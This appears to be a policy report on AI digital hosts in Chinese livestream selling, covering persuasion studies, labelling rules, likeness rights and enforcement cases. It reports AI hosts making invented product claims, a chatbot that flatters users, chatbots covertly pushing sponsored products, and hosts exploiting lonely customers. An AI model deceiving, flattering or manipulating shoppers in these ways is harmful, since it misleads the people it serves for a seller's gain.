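Digital hosts may have an advantage when the sales pitch is aggressive. *AI vs. Human Streamers* (2026), from Hohai University in Nanjing, starts from the idea that shoppers become suspicious when they notice someone trying to influence them. A human host who shouts that only three lipsticks are left probably earns a commission, while shoppers tend to see a machine as having nothing to gain.

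Two experiments varied the type of host and the intensity of the pitch. Under a high-pressure pitch, people thought the AI host was trying less hard to persuade them than a human host was. They were also less suspicious of the AI host and more willing to buy. The difference shrank when the pitch was gentle. It was also smaller when a brand's official account ran the livestream, probably because viewers expect a brand to promote its own products.

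The researchers suggest that platforms consider AI hosts for high-pressure promotions. A regulator could conclude the opposite. The seller behind a digital host has the same interest in the sale as a human presenter on commission, so shoppers who relax because they are listening to a machine are making a mistake.

#### How reliable is the research?

Much of the research on digital hosts measures what people say they would buy rather than what they buy. *From Avatars to Algorithms* (2026) reviews 41 studies of virtual hosts, 37 of them conducted in China. None provided evidence that the researchers had registered their plans in advance, and none published its data. Only nine reported checking whether participants had noticed the intended difference between conditions. Fewer than a third gave effect sizes, so for most of the studies a shop cannot tell whether a "significant" effect would mean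 one extra order in ten or one in a thousand.

Many of the studies also relied on students or other groups that are easy to recruit. A student who briefly watches a digital host in an experiment, with no money at stake, may react quite differently from a Douyin user who wants to buy a lipstick. The review covers avatars driven by human performers as well as AI hosts, which makes it even harder to draw conclusions about the software alone.

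For these reasons, the Tmall study and the randomised test of the chat assistant deserve more weight than the many more laboratory experiments on purchase intention. Those experiments are more useful for suggesting why a host succeeds or fails than for predicting sales.

### What happens when people learn that the seller is AI?

*Machines vs. Humans* (2019) reports the classic experiment on this question. Xueming Luo, Siliang Tong, Zheng Fang and Zhe Qu randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from a person or a chatbot. Some of those called by the chatbot learned at the start that the caller was a machine, while others learned later or not at all.

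When customers did not know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as well as experienced staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers became curt and thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, though the software was the same. The effect was smaller when the chatbot identified itself later, or when customers had used AI before.

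That result is historically important, but it is a poor guide to livestreams in 2026. The customers could not see the caller, so disclosure completely changed what they believed about it. They were also deciding about money with a company that had phoned them. Viewers of a digital host choose to watch, can see its face and can leave without being rude.

#### Labels on advertisements

Disclosure also reduced clicks in a newer study of advertisements by Anindya Ghose, Hyesoo Lee and two colleagues, who compared ads by human experts with versions that AI had modified or created from scratch. The fully AI-generated ads received up to 19% more clicks than the human ones, but disclosing the use of AI reduced clicks by 31.5%, according to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that the 31.5% figure comes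 from a field test.

If both percentages applied to the same campaign, an advertisement that would get 1,000 clicks with a human host would get 1,190 with an AI host and about 815 once the AI version was labelled. The advertiser would save on production but get almost a fifth fewer clicks than with the human version. The loss of clicks could be larger, since 19% is the top of the range, but the loss of sales could be smaller, since the people who stop clicking may be those who were least likely to buy.

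*AI Disguise* helps explain why a label could have such a large effect. It uses data on more than 16 billion views of display advertisements from over 7,000 advertisers. Advertisements with AI-generated images received more clicks than those with human-made images, but only when they did not look AI-generated. About 59% of AI-generated advertisements could pass as human-made, according to the Technical University of Munich. Vivid colours made people suspect AI, while large, prominent faces made an advertisement seem human-made.

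A realistic digital human in an advertisement can pass as a real person, and a label removes that advantage. The maker of such an advertisement therefore has more to lose from a label than someone who uses an obvious cartoon.

#### Labels on messages and chatbots

Labels have much less effect on whether people accept an argument or advice. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that policy messages were about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as coming from an expert AI model, labeled as coming from a human policy expert, or not labeled.

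*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) is closer to Chinese practice because it tests a label format that matches the CAC's existing rules. People rated labelled content as less accurate, but the label otherwise had limited effects. A shopper could likewise doubt a digital host's claims a little more and still buy a lipstick because it is cheap.

The most relevant comparison for an obviously artificial host may be *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). Its 2,610 participants used a chatbot that tended to flatter them, with either no label, a basic notice that it was AI, or a more specific warning about flattery or its effects. The basic notice did not significantly change any measure of how participants saw the chatbot, presumably because most had already worked out that it was AI.

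The specific warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's objectivity and quality. The strongest warning lowered their opinion of its quality by 0.14 standard deviations. The warnings had a limited effect on whether people followed the chatbot's advice, and did not significantly reduce their feeling that it understood and cared about them. A label might therefore do little to weaken the attachment that makes lonely customers buy from a brand character they chat with every evening.

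*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tests a stronger kind of disclosure in an online shop. One group received an explicit warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label stayed next to those products throughout the session. After the researchers explained the purpose of the experiment, sales fell by 5 percentage points in this group, almost exactly as much as in the groups without warnings.

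The later explanation changed no fewer minds in the group that saw the labels, which suggests that the labels had not given people what they needed to protect themselves. The researchers conclude that ordinary disclosure is not enough to make this kind of persuasion visible to shoppers. The experiment used a text chatbot, but the result is a reason not to expect too much from a small notice in the corner of a livestream.

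### Would a label that stays on screen cost sellers much?

The draft Measures would require a label to remain visible while the digital human is on screen. Unlike a disclosure at the start of a phone call, the label would still be visible to someone who joins a livestream two hours in.

Showing the label at the beginning matters because it can affect viewers almost immediately. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) measured electrical activity in the brain while people looked at faces with labels that were sometimes wrong. The labels changed responses associated with sorting and reassessing what someone sees, but not a response associated with emotion. This suggests that people use the label to judge what kind of face they are seeing. The results don't show whether people would buy from a labeled host or still notice the label after 20 minutes.

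The effect of a label on sales depends mainly on how many viewers had mistaken the host for a person. Suppose 100 people would buy from an unlabelled livestream, and a cheap, repetitive host fools perhaps 20 of them. If half of those 20 notice the label and a third of those who notice decide not to buy, the shop loses about three orders. With a very realistic host that fools 70, the same assumptions give a loss of about 12.

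These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why neither the 79.7% from the phone experiment nor the 31.5% from the advertising test should be applied directly to digital hosts. They also suggest that the label will matter more as the technology improves. Luo's double is a special case because Baidu had promoted it as AI, so most viewers probably knew what they were watching. They still placed orders worth 55 million yuan.

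Labels are likely to reduce sales more in recorded advertisements than in livestreams. Viewers of a 15-second video have little time to notice stiff hands or repeated gestures on their own, and a label can make them lose interest before they hear the price. Livestream viewers have more time to spot these signs without a label, and more time to be persuaded by a discount or a good answer.

A loss of sales would not necessarily be an argument against the label. If a shopper refuses to buy face cream after learning that the woman recommending it does not exist, the recommendation had depended on a false belief. The phone experiment supports a different view. The chatbot was as effective as experienced staff, so customers who hung up may have rejected a good offer out of prejudice. Which view is right depends on whether the sales pitch relies on the host being a person. An accurate reading of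 a printer's specifications is just as useful from a digital host, but a digital host's claim to have dry skin is false.

A prominent AI label could also make high-pressure sales pitches more effective. *AI vs. Human Streamers* suggests that shoppers are less suspicious of aggressive selling when they think a machine is doing it. Putting the operating business's name next to the label might counter this by reminding viewers who profits from the sale. A platform could test the idea fairly cheaply by showing different labels to randomly chosen viewers of the same livestream and counting returns and complaints as well as orders.

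## Which rules already apply, and how are they enforced?

Chinese law already covers most of the ways a digital host can do harm. Sellers must get permission to copy someone's face or voice, avoid false claims and tell viewers that a host is artificial. Since 1 February 2026, livestream sellers have had to keep viewers informed of this throughout the broadcast. Enforcement is less complete. Regulators have fined companies for false advertisements and had platforms deal with thousands of accounts that impersonated celebrities, but a seller whose only violation is hiding the AI notice will usually get a chance to correct it before facing a fine.

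### Copying a real person

The Civil Code, in force since 2021, protects faces and voices. Article 1018 defines a portrait as an image that makes a particular person recognisable. Article 1019 prohibits making, using or publishing a portrait without consent, apart from exceptions such as news reporting. It also specifically prohibits forging one with information technology. Article 1023 extends similar protection to voices.

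The Code also helps presenters who have agreed to a digital double and later disagree with the brand about its use. When a licence is unclear, Article 1021 requires courts to interpret it in favour of the person portrayed. A presenter who licensed their face for "promotional videos" could therefore argue that the licence does not cover nightly livestreams. If the licence has no fixed term, Article 1022 lets either side end it with reasonable notice.

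In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court decided China's first case about an AI-generated voice. It ruled that using AI to recreate an identifiable voice without consent can infringe the speaker's rights, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). The claimant was a voice actor. A company that owned the copyright in her recordings had given them to a software developer, which turned them into a text-to-speech voice. The court held that owning a recording did not include the right to clone the speaker's voice. A shop with years of footage of a former presenter is in a similar position. It may own the videos, but it still needs the presenter's permission to build a digital host from them.

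On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidelines, its first on disputes involving AI. Under the guidelines, lower courts should treat generating and using an identifiable digital figure of someone without their consent as an infringement, according to 央视新闻's *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则* (2026). Using the figure to make false statements that damage the person's reputation is a further infringement. Close relatives can sue over an unauthorised digital copy of someone who has died.

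Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* describes the voice violation as training a model on someone's voice without permission to produce a recognisable imitation. A vendor that mixed thousands of voices into a general model would not clearly violate the guidelines if no speaker were recognisable in the output.

In *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes* (Chen Xi, 2026), the lawyer Wu Xiaolin sums up the standard as "identifiable equals infringement" and calls it a breakthrough. "Breakthrough" is a little generous, because the Civil Code already defined a portrait by whether people could recognise the person. The guidelines are useful mainly because they remove any doubt that the same test applies to generated figures, but they don't make the test much easier to apply. Feng Anrong, who runs an AI production studio,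 says that blended faces and slightly altered voices make infringement hard to establish. For example, a digital host with one actress's eyes and another's jaw might remind viewers of both without being clearly recognisable as either.

An AI label does not replace consent. A shop that displays "AI-generated" beside an unlicensed copy of an actress has disclosed its use of AI, but it still needs her consent to use her face.

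Accounts on several platforms used a close copy of the actress Wu Yue's face and manner of speaking to sell cosmetics. According to *AI“演员”方桃子被罚的背后* (宋, 2026), the account behind the copy had previously imitated other public figures, including Deng Yaping and Guo Jingjing. A seller like this can switch to a new face as soon as one celebrity complains. The guidelines let people ask for an injunction when waiting for a judgment could cause serious and irreversible harm, but each celebrity would still have to find the copy and go to court.

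#### What can shoppers claim?

Shoppers can also claim punitive damages. Under the guidelines, courts should support these claims when a seller uses AI to imitate a celebrity and this amounts to fraud. The consumer protection law normally sets the damages at three times the price, with a minimum of 500 yuan. Someone who paid 99 yuan for a face cream because an AI imitation of an actress recommended it could claim a refund and another 500 yuan.

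In theory, compensating buyers could cost a seller more than a regulator's fine. The fish-oil seller who copied the television presenter Li Zimeng took more than 1,000 orders and paid a fine of 200,000 yuan. If 1,000 buyers had each won the minimum of 500 yuan, the seller would have owed 500,000 yuan. But few people will go to court over a cheap product, so the threat is probably greater for sellers of expensive ones.

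#### Does an invented host have any protection?

An invented host has no portrait right, because there is no real person to recognise, but its owner may have copyright in the pictures. The Beijing Internet Court's collection of AI cases (北京互联网法院, *涉人工智能典型案例*, 2025) includes a dispute over a picture of a young woman that the claimant, Li, made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Another internet user, Liu, cut off Li's watermark and used the picture in an article.

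The court held that the picture was a work of art protected by copyright because Li had made creative choices in selecting the model, writing the prompts and adjusting the settings. A beauty brand that designed its own digital host with similar care could use this reasoning against a competitor that copied the host's pictures. The brand would have a weaker case if it had accepted the first face the software produced.

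### Telling viewers that the host is artificial

China introduced labelling requirements for AI content in stages, starting with software providers. The deep synthesis rules, 国家互联网信息办公室、工业和信息化部、公安部's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), took effect on 10 January 2023 and cover generated faces, face swaps, controlled poses, synthetic speech and digital characters. The software provider must add a conspicuous label when such content might mislead the public, and Article 18 prohibits anyone from removing or hiding the label.

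Under Article 14 of these rules, a company that offers tools for editing faces or voices must prompt its customers to inform the people whose faces or voices they edit and get their separate consent. The article does not require the company to check that the consent exists. A company could comply by showing a notice before each upload, even if some customers clicked through it and lied about having consent.

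Other duties apply only to the vendor, which must verify its customers' identities, check both what they upload and what the software produces, and carry out a security assessment of any tool that generates faces or voices. 解 and colleagues explain that the algorithm filing requirement already applies to both providers and technical supporters. Once they have filed, they must display the filing number on their website or app, so a shop can easily check a vendor before paying for a year's subscription.

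The main weakness of these duties is that they fall mostly on the software company. A cosmetics brand that publishes a digital host is only a "user", with few specific duties beyond leaving the label intact and following the law. The deep synthesis rules also set no fines of their own, and Article 22 refers regulators to the penalties in other laws.

The labelling measures of September 2025 extended responsibility to the people who publish AI content and the platforms that show it. They require both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata. A video needs a visible label in its opening frame and near the player, and may have more in the middle or at the end. People who upload AI content must declare it. Platforms must check for hidden labels and add their own notice when they find one.

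This works reasonably well for a finished video. It suits a livestream less well, because a shopper may arrive two hours after the opening picture and no video file exists until the broadcast ends.

#### The continuous notice in livestreams

Article 37 of the livestream rules applies when the operator of a livestream room uses pictures or video of people generated by "AI or other technologies" to sell. The operator must label them and continuously remind consumers ("持续向消费者提示") that the person they are watching was generated by technology.

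A continuous notice to buyers was already compulsory when the CAC published the draft Measures in April. *China Stiffens Oversight of USD644 Billion Livestream E-Commerce Sector* (Zhang, 2026) reported in January that AI hosts would have to remind consumers "constantly". According to 蒋 and colleagues, Shenzhen's market regulator interprets the rule the same way in its public advice and suggests wording that means "this content is generated by AI".

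The article doesn't specify the notice's size, position or colour. It doesn't explicitly require text either, so a seller could argue that a spoken reminder every few minutes is enough. That argument would be risky, because a viewer who joined between reminders would not know that the host was artificial, and the word "continuously" would lose most of its meaning.

Article 26 requires the operator to display the actual seller's name, address and contact details continuously and conspicuously ("以显著方式"). Article 37 is less demanding, since it leaves out that phrase and relies on other labelling rules for the details. Jiangxi province has gone further in a compliance guide that takes effect on 25 December 2026. *5类主体纳入监管 AI主播须亮明身份！江西直播带货有了合规说明书* (郭 and 朱, 2026) reports that the notice there must be both continuous and prominent.

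Under Articles 26 and 37, viewers should already know that the host is artificial and which business is selling the product. But Article 26 lets the operator show a link instead of the seller's details, so many viewers will see only an icon and never open it.

#### Who has to show it?

The room operator is responsible for the notice about a digital host. 李, 倪 and colleagues (2026) explain in *《直播电商监督管理办法》解析系列（中）* that an agency running a brand's livestream must also fulfil an operator's duties, and can't avoid them by calling itself a service provider. The rules also cover sellers who move their broadcasts to a private WeChat group, a mini-program or their own app, so a brand can't drop the notice by moving its digital host off Douyin.

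Article 37 also makes the operator responsible for what a digital host says, unless another rule provides otherwise. If the rented software generates a false health claim about a lipstick, the regulator can pursue the brand or its agency without first working out which company's language model produced it. The brand may be able to recover its losses from the vendor, depending on their contract.

#### What the notice does not cover

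Article 37 applies to livestream selling, so an ordinary recorded advertisement needs only the labels required by the more general rules. The article refers to pictures and video of people, not to voices. A shop that plays a synthetic voice over real footage of a face cream would have to follow the deep synthesis and labelling rules, but probably not the continuous notice rule.

Human-driven avatars are a harder case. An operator could argue that AI generates nothing, because a performer controls the figure and an ordinary graphics program draws it. The regulator could reasonably reply that the words "or other technologies" cover these avatars, because software still generates the person on the screen. The draft would settle the point, because its definition includes figures that a real person controls.

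#### How sellers hide the label

北京青年报 reports that many sellers shrink the AI label until it is hard to read, or remove it, and pass off the generated material as real footage. In one dispute, a shopper in Chengdu bought three boxes of nappies after watching an AI-generated "researcher" in a white coat explain them. The figure was made from a mass-produced template, and its AI label was placed where shoppers would hardly notice it. The nappies absorbed badly and the baby's skin turned red.

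Software companies make this easier. 宋 tested a popular video generator and found that customers could pay extra to remove the "AI-generated" mark when they exported a video.

The paid option can be legal. The labelling measures allow a provider to supply content without a visible label at the customer's request, as long as the user agreement makes the customer responsible for labelling it and the provider keeps records for at least six months. This is useful to a film studio that wants to put the notice in its own credits, but it also lets a dishonest shop get a copy without a visible label quite easily. The platform then has to find the hidden label or recognise the figure as artificial.

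#### What does a missing label cost?

Under Article 59, the market regulator first orders the operator to correct a missing notice. It can impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if the operator refuses or the case is serious. If the CAC handles the case, Article 65 allows it to impose similar fines and to suspend the service.

Some sellers may be able to afford the smaller fines. Suppose a shop with a very realistic host sells 300,000 yuan of goods a month without a label, and would lose 12% of those orders if it showed one. At a gross margin of 30%, the label would cost the shop 10,800 yuan a month in profit, about as much as the smallest fine. If nobody complained for half a year, omitting the label would have been profitable even after that fine.

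Losing viewers could hurt the shop much more. Once regulators confirm a violation and notify the platform, it must act, for example by limiting the room's audience, suspending broadcasts or closing the account. 蒋 and colleagues call this control over traffic the regulators' most powerful weapon. It also works faster than a fine.

### Making false claims

The Advertising Law applies to false claims whether a person or a digital human makes them. In October 2025 the market regulator in Beijing's Haidian district penalised a company that had faked a video of a presenter from the state broadcaster CCTV. In the video, the fake presenter claimed that deep-sea fish oil, an ordinary food, could cure dizziness, headaches, numb hands and feet, and weak limbs. The details match the Li Zimeng case.

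The fine of 200,000 yuan in that case fits the law's formula. A company that publishes a false advertisement normally pays a fine of three to five times the advertisement's cost. If that cost cannot be calculated or is obviously too low, the fine is 200,000 to 1 million yuan. This second part matters because AI advertisements can cost almost nothing to make. Without it, a fraudster who spent 300 yuan on a video might be fined only 900 yuan.

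#### The actress who wore contact lenses

The clearest recent enforcement case involves Fang Taozi, the heroine of an AI-generated short drama. 凤凰网's *“戴了一天很舒服”，没有眼睛的AI演员代言美瞳被罚6.8万* (2026) reports that her makers gave her freckles, dark circles under her eyes and slightly patchy foundation. Two days after the series began, they opened a social media account in her name, with videos of her cooking, exercising and buying flowers. The account gained more than 400,000 followers in 30 days.

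Her first paid advertisement, in August 2026, was for coloured contact lenses. She said she had worn them all day, found them comfortable and could blink without worrying. On 13 November the market regulator in Guangzhou's Panyu district fined her operating company 68,288 yuan.

The regulator found two violations. The company had published the advertisement without the approval required for contact lenses, which are in the strictest of China's three classes of medical devices. It had also invented the experience of using the product. Zhu Wei, a law professor who advises the China Advertising Association, told 宋 that the penalty was justified because the product needed approval, and that invented figures should not face a general ban on advertising. His reason covers only the first violation. If Fang Taozi had advertised lipstick, the company would not have needed medical device approval,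 but her claim to have worn it all day would still have been false.

Her case also shows a gap in the rules for endorsers, the people who recommend products in advertisements. The Advertising Law bars endorsers from advertising medical devices and from recommending anything they have not used. 中国宁波网's *“AI演员方桃子代言美瞳广告”被罚6.82万* (2026) points out that a virtual figure is not legally an endorser, so a company can get the effect of an endorsement without either restriction. In this case the regulator got around the problem by treating the script itself as false.

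When a real person licenses a digital double, however, Zhu sees no essential difference between the double's endorsement and an ordinary one, and would hold the real person responsible. On that view, a celebrity whose double recommends a face cream should have tried the cream, even if they never entered the studio.

The lawyer Li Yunkai also points out that the advertisement continued the drama's story. Without a clear advertising notice, followers might have taken it for part of the plot or for the character's own advice. An AI label would not have solved this, because a viewer can know that Fang Taozi is artificial and still not realise that someone paid for her recommendation.

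#### Was the fine large enough?

Fang Taozi's account listed prices of 168,000 yuan for a video of up to 20 seconds and 258,000 yuan for one longer than a minute. The fine was 41% of the lower price, so it looks like a minor business expense.

But list prices are a poor guide to what the advertiser paid. If the whole fine had been for false advertising, at three to five times the advertising cost, that cost would have been about 14,000 to 23,000 yuan, roughly a tenth of the list price. Either the company gave its first advertiser a very large discount, or the regulator reduced the fine. A fine of several times the fee actually paid would deter other operators much more than one of less than half that fee.

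郭 and 朱 describe a case that did not depend on AI, in which a ceramics company in Jingdezhen lost 287,200 yuan in fines and confiscated money for suggesting that tableware from other cities was local. That is more than four times what the seller lost over an artificial actress's false claim about something she had put in her eyes.

#### When is a livestream an advertisement?

Article 35 of the livestream rules, in force since February 2026, explains when a broadcast counts as advertising and so comes under the Advertising Law. China Briefing's *China Livestream Advertising* (2026) shows that the "new" livestream advertising rules that English-language readers learned of in May 2026 are this article, not a separate set of rules.

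Article 35, which does not mention AI, describes two main cases of advertising. In the first, a natural person with "a certain level of influence", other than the seller, recommends a product in their own name or image. In the second, someone records or edits promotional material from a livestream and publishes it elsewhere. A final clause covers anything else that amounts to advertising.

An invented digital host does not fit the first case because it is not a natural person. A licensed digital double of Luo Yonghao probably does, since it uses his image and influence. The second case covers both. If a shop cuts 15 seconds from its digital host's overnight broadcast and posts the clip on Xiaohongshu, the clip will usually be an advertisement, regardless of who or what appears in it.

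A seller gains little by arguing that its livestream is not an advertisement. Article 34 prohibits false claims in any livestream sale and specifically mentions using AI to invent commercial information or impersonate others. When the false claim is not an advertisement, the law against unfair competition sets the penalty, which in serious cases can reach 2 million yuan, 20 times the largest fine for a missing AI notice.

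### Leaving a digital host unattended

Several of the livestream rules depend on someone monitoring the broadcast. Article 31 requires the operator to correct presenters' mistakes immediately. Read literally, this does not apply to a digital host, because the rules define presenters as natural persons. But the operator is still responsible for any misleading claim the host makes, so it has a strong reason to respond quickly if, for example, the host tells a viewer incorrectly which box of rice dumplings contains pork.

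The same article requires the operator to manage viewers' comments in real time and deal with illegal ones, whoever is presenting. Unlike Douyin's own policy, it does not explicitly require a human supervisor, so a shop could use software to filter the comments. But if the software missed an illegal comment overnight, the shop would have trouble claiming that it was managing comments in real time.

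Article 30 is harder to apply. It requires the operator to review what the host will show and explain, including the props, before each broadcast. This is easy with looped video and stored answers, but a real-time host generates its answers during the broadcast, so nobody can review them beforehand. The shop can check the product database and test the host with likely questions, but the article doesn't specify whether that is enough.

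Complaints about a digital host can be checked against records, because platforms must keep recordings of sales livestreams, along with viewers' interactions and order details, for at least three years. A shopper who relied on a wrong answer can ask the platform for the relevant records instead of relying on memory to prove what the host said.

### How much enforcement is there?

On 6 November 2026, the CAC announced its most relevant campaign, in which it had directed platforms to remove material that used AI to impersonate public figures. Platforms had dealt with more than 47,000 items and 3,961 accounts. 界面's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026) reproduces the notice.

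The CAC describes four types of case. The first is unauthorised selling, for which it gives the partly masked names of seven accounts on WeChat, Douyin and Xiaohongshu. These accounts promoted goods by copying celebrities' faces or voices or using pictures of celebrities' relatives. The other types are rumours (such as false stories about celebrities with Alzheimer's disease), fake accounts that attract followers, and vulgar videos. The totals cover all four types, so they don't show how many of the 3,961 accounts sold anything.

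These figures are separate from those for Douyin's October campaign against fake personas, although both include about 47,000 pieces of removed content. Douyin alone penalised more than 20,000 accounts, five times the CAC's total for all platforms. The CAC reports no fines for the accounts it names, only that platforms dealt with them according to law and their own terms. A seller who lost an account might open another.

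SAMR handles the false advertisements. In April 2026 it began a half-year campaign to clean up internet advertising, and AI-generated advertisements were among its priorities. Market regulators handled 22,800 cases of illegal internet advertising in the first nine months of the year, and fines and confiscated money totaled more than 100 million yuan, according to 戴 (2026), in *应对AI广告新挑战！市场监管总局将出台一批“小快灵”合规指引*. If the total was just over 100 million, the average was about 4,400 yuan per case. SAMR did not give a separate figure for AI, so the data don't show whether Fang Taozi's much larger fine was typical of AI cases.

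On 10 November Liu Hui, a senior official in SAMR's advertising department, promised a set of short, practical compliance guides. The three Liu named cover outdoor advertising, vulgar advertising and the enforcement of rules on livestream advertising. None is specifically about AI, although the headline of 戴's report presents the guides as a response to AI advertising. But the livestream guide could well include digital hosts, and Liu also promised closer supervision of AI advertisements, especially for medicine, food, education and finance.

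Liu acknowledged that the existing rules fit new kinds of advertising less and less well. One reason is that AI lets a company show different versions of an advertisement to different people. An inspector who watches an advertisement for joint cream might see a harmless description, while an elderly viewer sees a fake doctor promising a cure. The inspector would need the platform's records to find the second version.

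Jiangxi's guide is an example of local regulators filling in details before the national agencies do. Besides the prominent AI notice, it requires sellers to get consent from anyone whose image a virtual host uses. It also describes when shoppers can claim compensation from a platform that can't identify the seller. Such guides can help small shops understand the rules, but a shop that sells nationwide may find that "continuous" means something slightly different in each province.

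### Why the companion rules leave out most sales hosts

The AI companion rules of July 2026 cover continuing emotional interaction and exclude task-oriented uses such as customer service, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). A digital host that explains a lipstick's shade or a printer's ink costs does a similar task. It talks to many viewers at once and has no continuing relationship with any of them.

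Xinhua's list of excluded uses does not name livestream selling, so calling a figure a "host" or "customer service assistant" would not be enough to exempt it from the rules. A brand whose character comforts the same customer every evening could still be covered.

That brand would then have to remind customers to take a break after two hours, step in when they show signs of dependency, and let them copy or delete their chat histories. It would also need consent before sharing the conversations with other companies, which would make it harder to use a customer's troubles to target advertisements.

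### What the law already required

The table lists the main duties that applied to a selling digital human before any new Measures.

| Duty | Who is responsible | Existing rule | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get consent to copy a recognisable face or voice | Whoever makes or uses the copy | Civil Code, Articles 1019 and 1023 | Damages or an injunction |
| Get separate consent before editing a face or voice | The customer, after a reminder from the software provider | Deep synthesis rules, Article 14 | Penalties under other laws |
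| File the algorithm, if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people | Software provider and technical supporter | Deep synthesis rules, Article 19 | Penalties under other laws |
| Label generated people and voices that could mislead the public | Software provider | Deep synthesis rules, Article 17; labelling measures of 2025 | Penalties under other laws |
| Declare AI content when uploading it | Brand, seller or agency | Labelling measures of 2025 | Penalties under other laws; platform sanctions |
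| Continuously remind livestream viewers that the host is AI-generated | Room operator, including an agency that runs the room | Livestream rules, Article 37 | Correction order, then 10,000–100,000 yuan |
| Continuously show who is selling the goods, or a link to this | Room operator | Livestream rules, Article 26 | Correction order, then up to 10,000 yuan |
| Review the content beforehand and manage comments live | Room operator | Livestream rules, Articles 30 and 31 | Correction order, then 10,000–100,000 yuan |
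| Make no false claims, including invented experience of a product | Advertiser or room operator; others involved in the advertisement may share liability | Advertising Law; livestream rules, Article 34 | Usually three to five times the advertisement's cost; up to 2 million yuan for serious false promotion outside advertising |
| Get approval before advertising a medical device | Advertiser; the publisher has to check | Advertising Law | An order to stop and a fine |
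| Prevent sellers from using AI to deceive shoppers or impersonate people | Livestream platform | Livestream rules, Article 17 | Correction order, then 10,000–100,000 yuan |

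## What would the draft require of sellers, advertisers and platforms?

A brand that already follows the livestream rules would have to make four main changes. It would have to display a label with the characters 数字人 ("digital human") for as long as the figure is on screen, in recorded advertisements as well as livestreams. It would also have to monitor risks and keep logs itself, sign an agreement with its software vendor about content and data, and retire the figure if the person it copies withdraws consent. Much of the rest of the draft repeats existing law.

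The draft is not yet binding. The consultation closed on 6 May 2026, and no final text appears to have come out by early December. In August, 陈 urged the CAC to adopt the rules soon and add detailed penalty standards.

The CAC finished the companion chatbot rules much faster. It published the draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）* (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025), on 27 December, took comments until 25 January and issued the final rules on 10 April, 75 days after comments closed. At that pace, the digital human rules would have appeared around 20 July.

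The CAC narrowed the companion rules before finalizing them. The December draft covered emotional interaction with a simulated human personality, while the final version covers such interaction only if it is continuing. The wording of the digital human draft may also change before it is final.

### Who is covered, and what does the CAC encourage?

The draft applies to organisations and individuals that use digital humans to provide online information services to the public in mainland China, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures*. It would cover a French cosmetics company using a digital host to sell to shoppers in Shanghai. It probably would not cover a Chinese exporter whose digital host appears only in advertisements abroad.

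The CAC wants companies to use digital humans in more fields. GMT8 Press' *The National Internet Information Office seeks opinions* reports that the draft promotes demonstration projects, provided the technology is safe and controllable. 陈 reports that it also promotes research and cooperation between universities and industry, with demonstrations in government and public services. Neither source mentions a subsidy or an exemption for sellers, so a shop would gain little from this part of the draft.

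Article 3 keeps the special rules for fields such as medicine, education and games. 黄 explains that these apply in addition to the digital human rules. A digital doctor that advertises a medical device would need a label, and the advertiser would still need approval.

### Permission to copy a person

Under Article 7, anyone who uses sensitive personal data to model a digital human, generate its appearance or build a scene must first inform the person and get separate consent. 黄 says this probably covers a cloned presenter's facial features, voice, movements and habits of speech. A general promise in an employment contract to "take part in promotion" would not be enough.

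Article 7 mostly restates Chinese privacy law, which already requires separate consent for sensitive data. It is more direct than the deep synthesis rules, which only make the software company prompt its customer to get consent. The brand and the vendor would both be using the presenter's data, so neither could safely rely on the other to have obtained consent.

The lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues write in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026) that the draft extends protection to well-known pen names, stage names and online names. The draft goes further than the companion rules here, but the Civil Code already protects such names when their use would confuse the public. The draft's ban on mocking or defacing someone's likeness also follows the Code.

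The main addition is what happens when the person withdraws consent. 段 and colleagues report that the digital human must then be deregistered (注销).

#### How close can a lookalike come?

Article 7 applies when somebody's data is used, which leaves a gap for lookalikes. If a brand asks an image generator for "an elegant actress of about forty" and gets a face that resembles a star, it has not collected any data about her, so it could argue that it did not need her separate consent. It would still have a problem under the Civil Code if viewers recognised her.

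A brand could also hire an unknown woman who looks like the star and make a digital clone of her. The lookalike's consent would satisfy Article 7 for her own data, but it would not give the brand any right to the star's portrait.

According to the legal publishing site Mondaq, the consent rules are likely to be particularly relevant to "lookalike" spokespeople. 黄 recommends getting permission whenever a digital human closely resembles a particular person. Neither source specifies how close the resemblance must be. A brand could show the face to 50 people before launch and ask whom it reminds them of. If 20 name the same actress, the brand should choose another face.

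### What a digital host may not do

Articles 11, 12 and 18 would prohibit unlawful content and the use of digital humans for false promotion, malicious inducement to spend, and fraud. Companies would also have to guard against sexually suggestive, violent or discriminatory content. Mondaq points out that Chinese law already prohibits false promotion and improper inducement.

It is hard to say what makes an inducement "malicious" (恶意). If a host says only three lipsticks are left when the warehouse has 3,000, the claim is already objectionable because it is false, so the word "malicious" adds nothing. If only three are left and the host repeats this every minute, the pitch is irritating but probably lawful. A better candidate is a host that picks out a lonely customer and says that buying a lipstick would prove their friendship.

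黄 advises retailers not to use excessive emotional design to keep people watching or buying, and not to obstruct those who want to leave.

Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, argues in *数字虚拟人治理有了可行性前瞻性方案* (2026), a report on the news site 环球网, that digital humans can covertly manipulate behaviour and so induce spending far more effectively than traditional advertising. The Tmall study does not support this for ordinary hosts, since the basic ones sold only slightly more than a product page did. The claim is more plausible for a character that remembers each customer.

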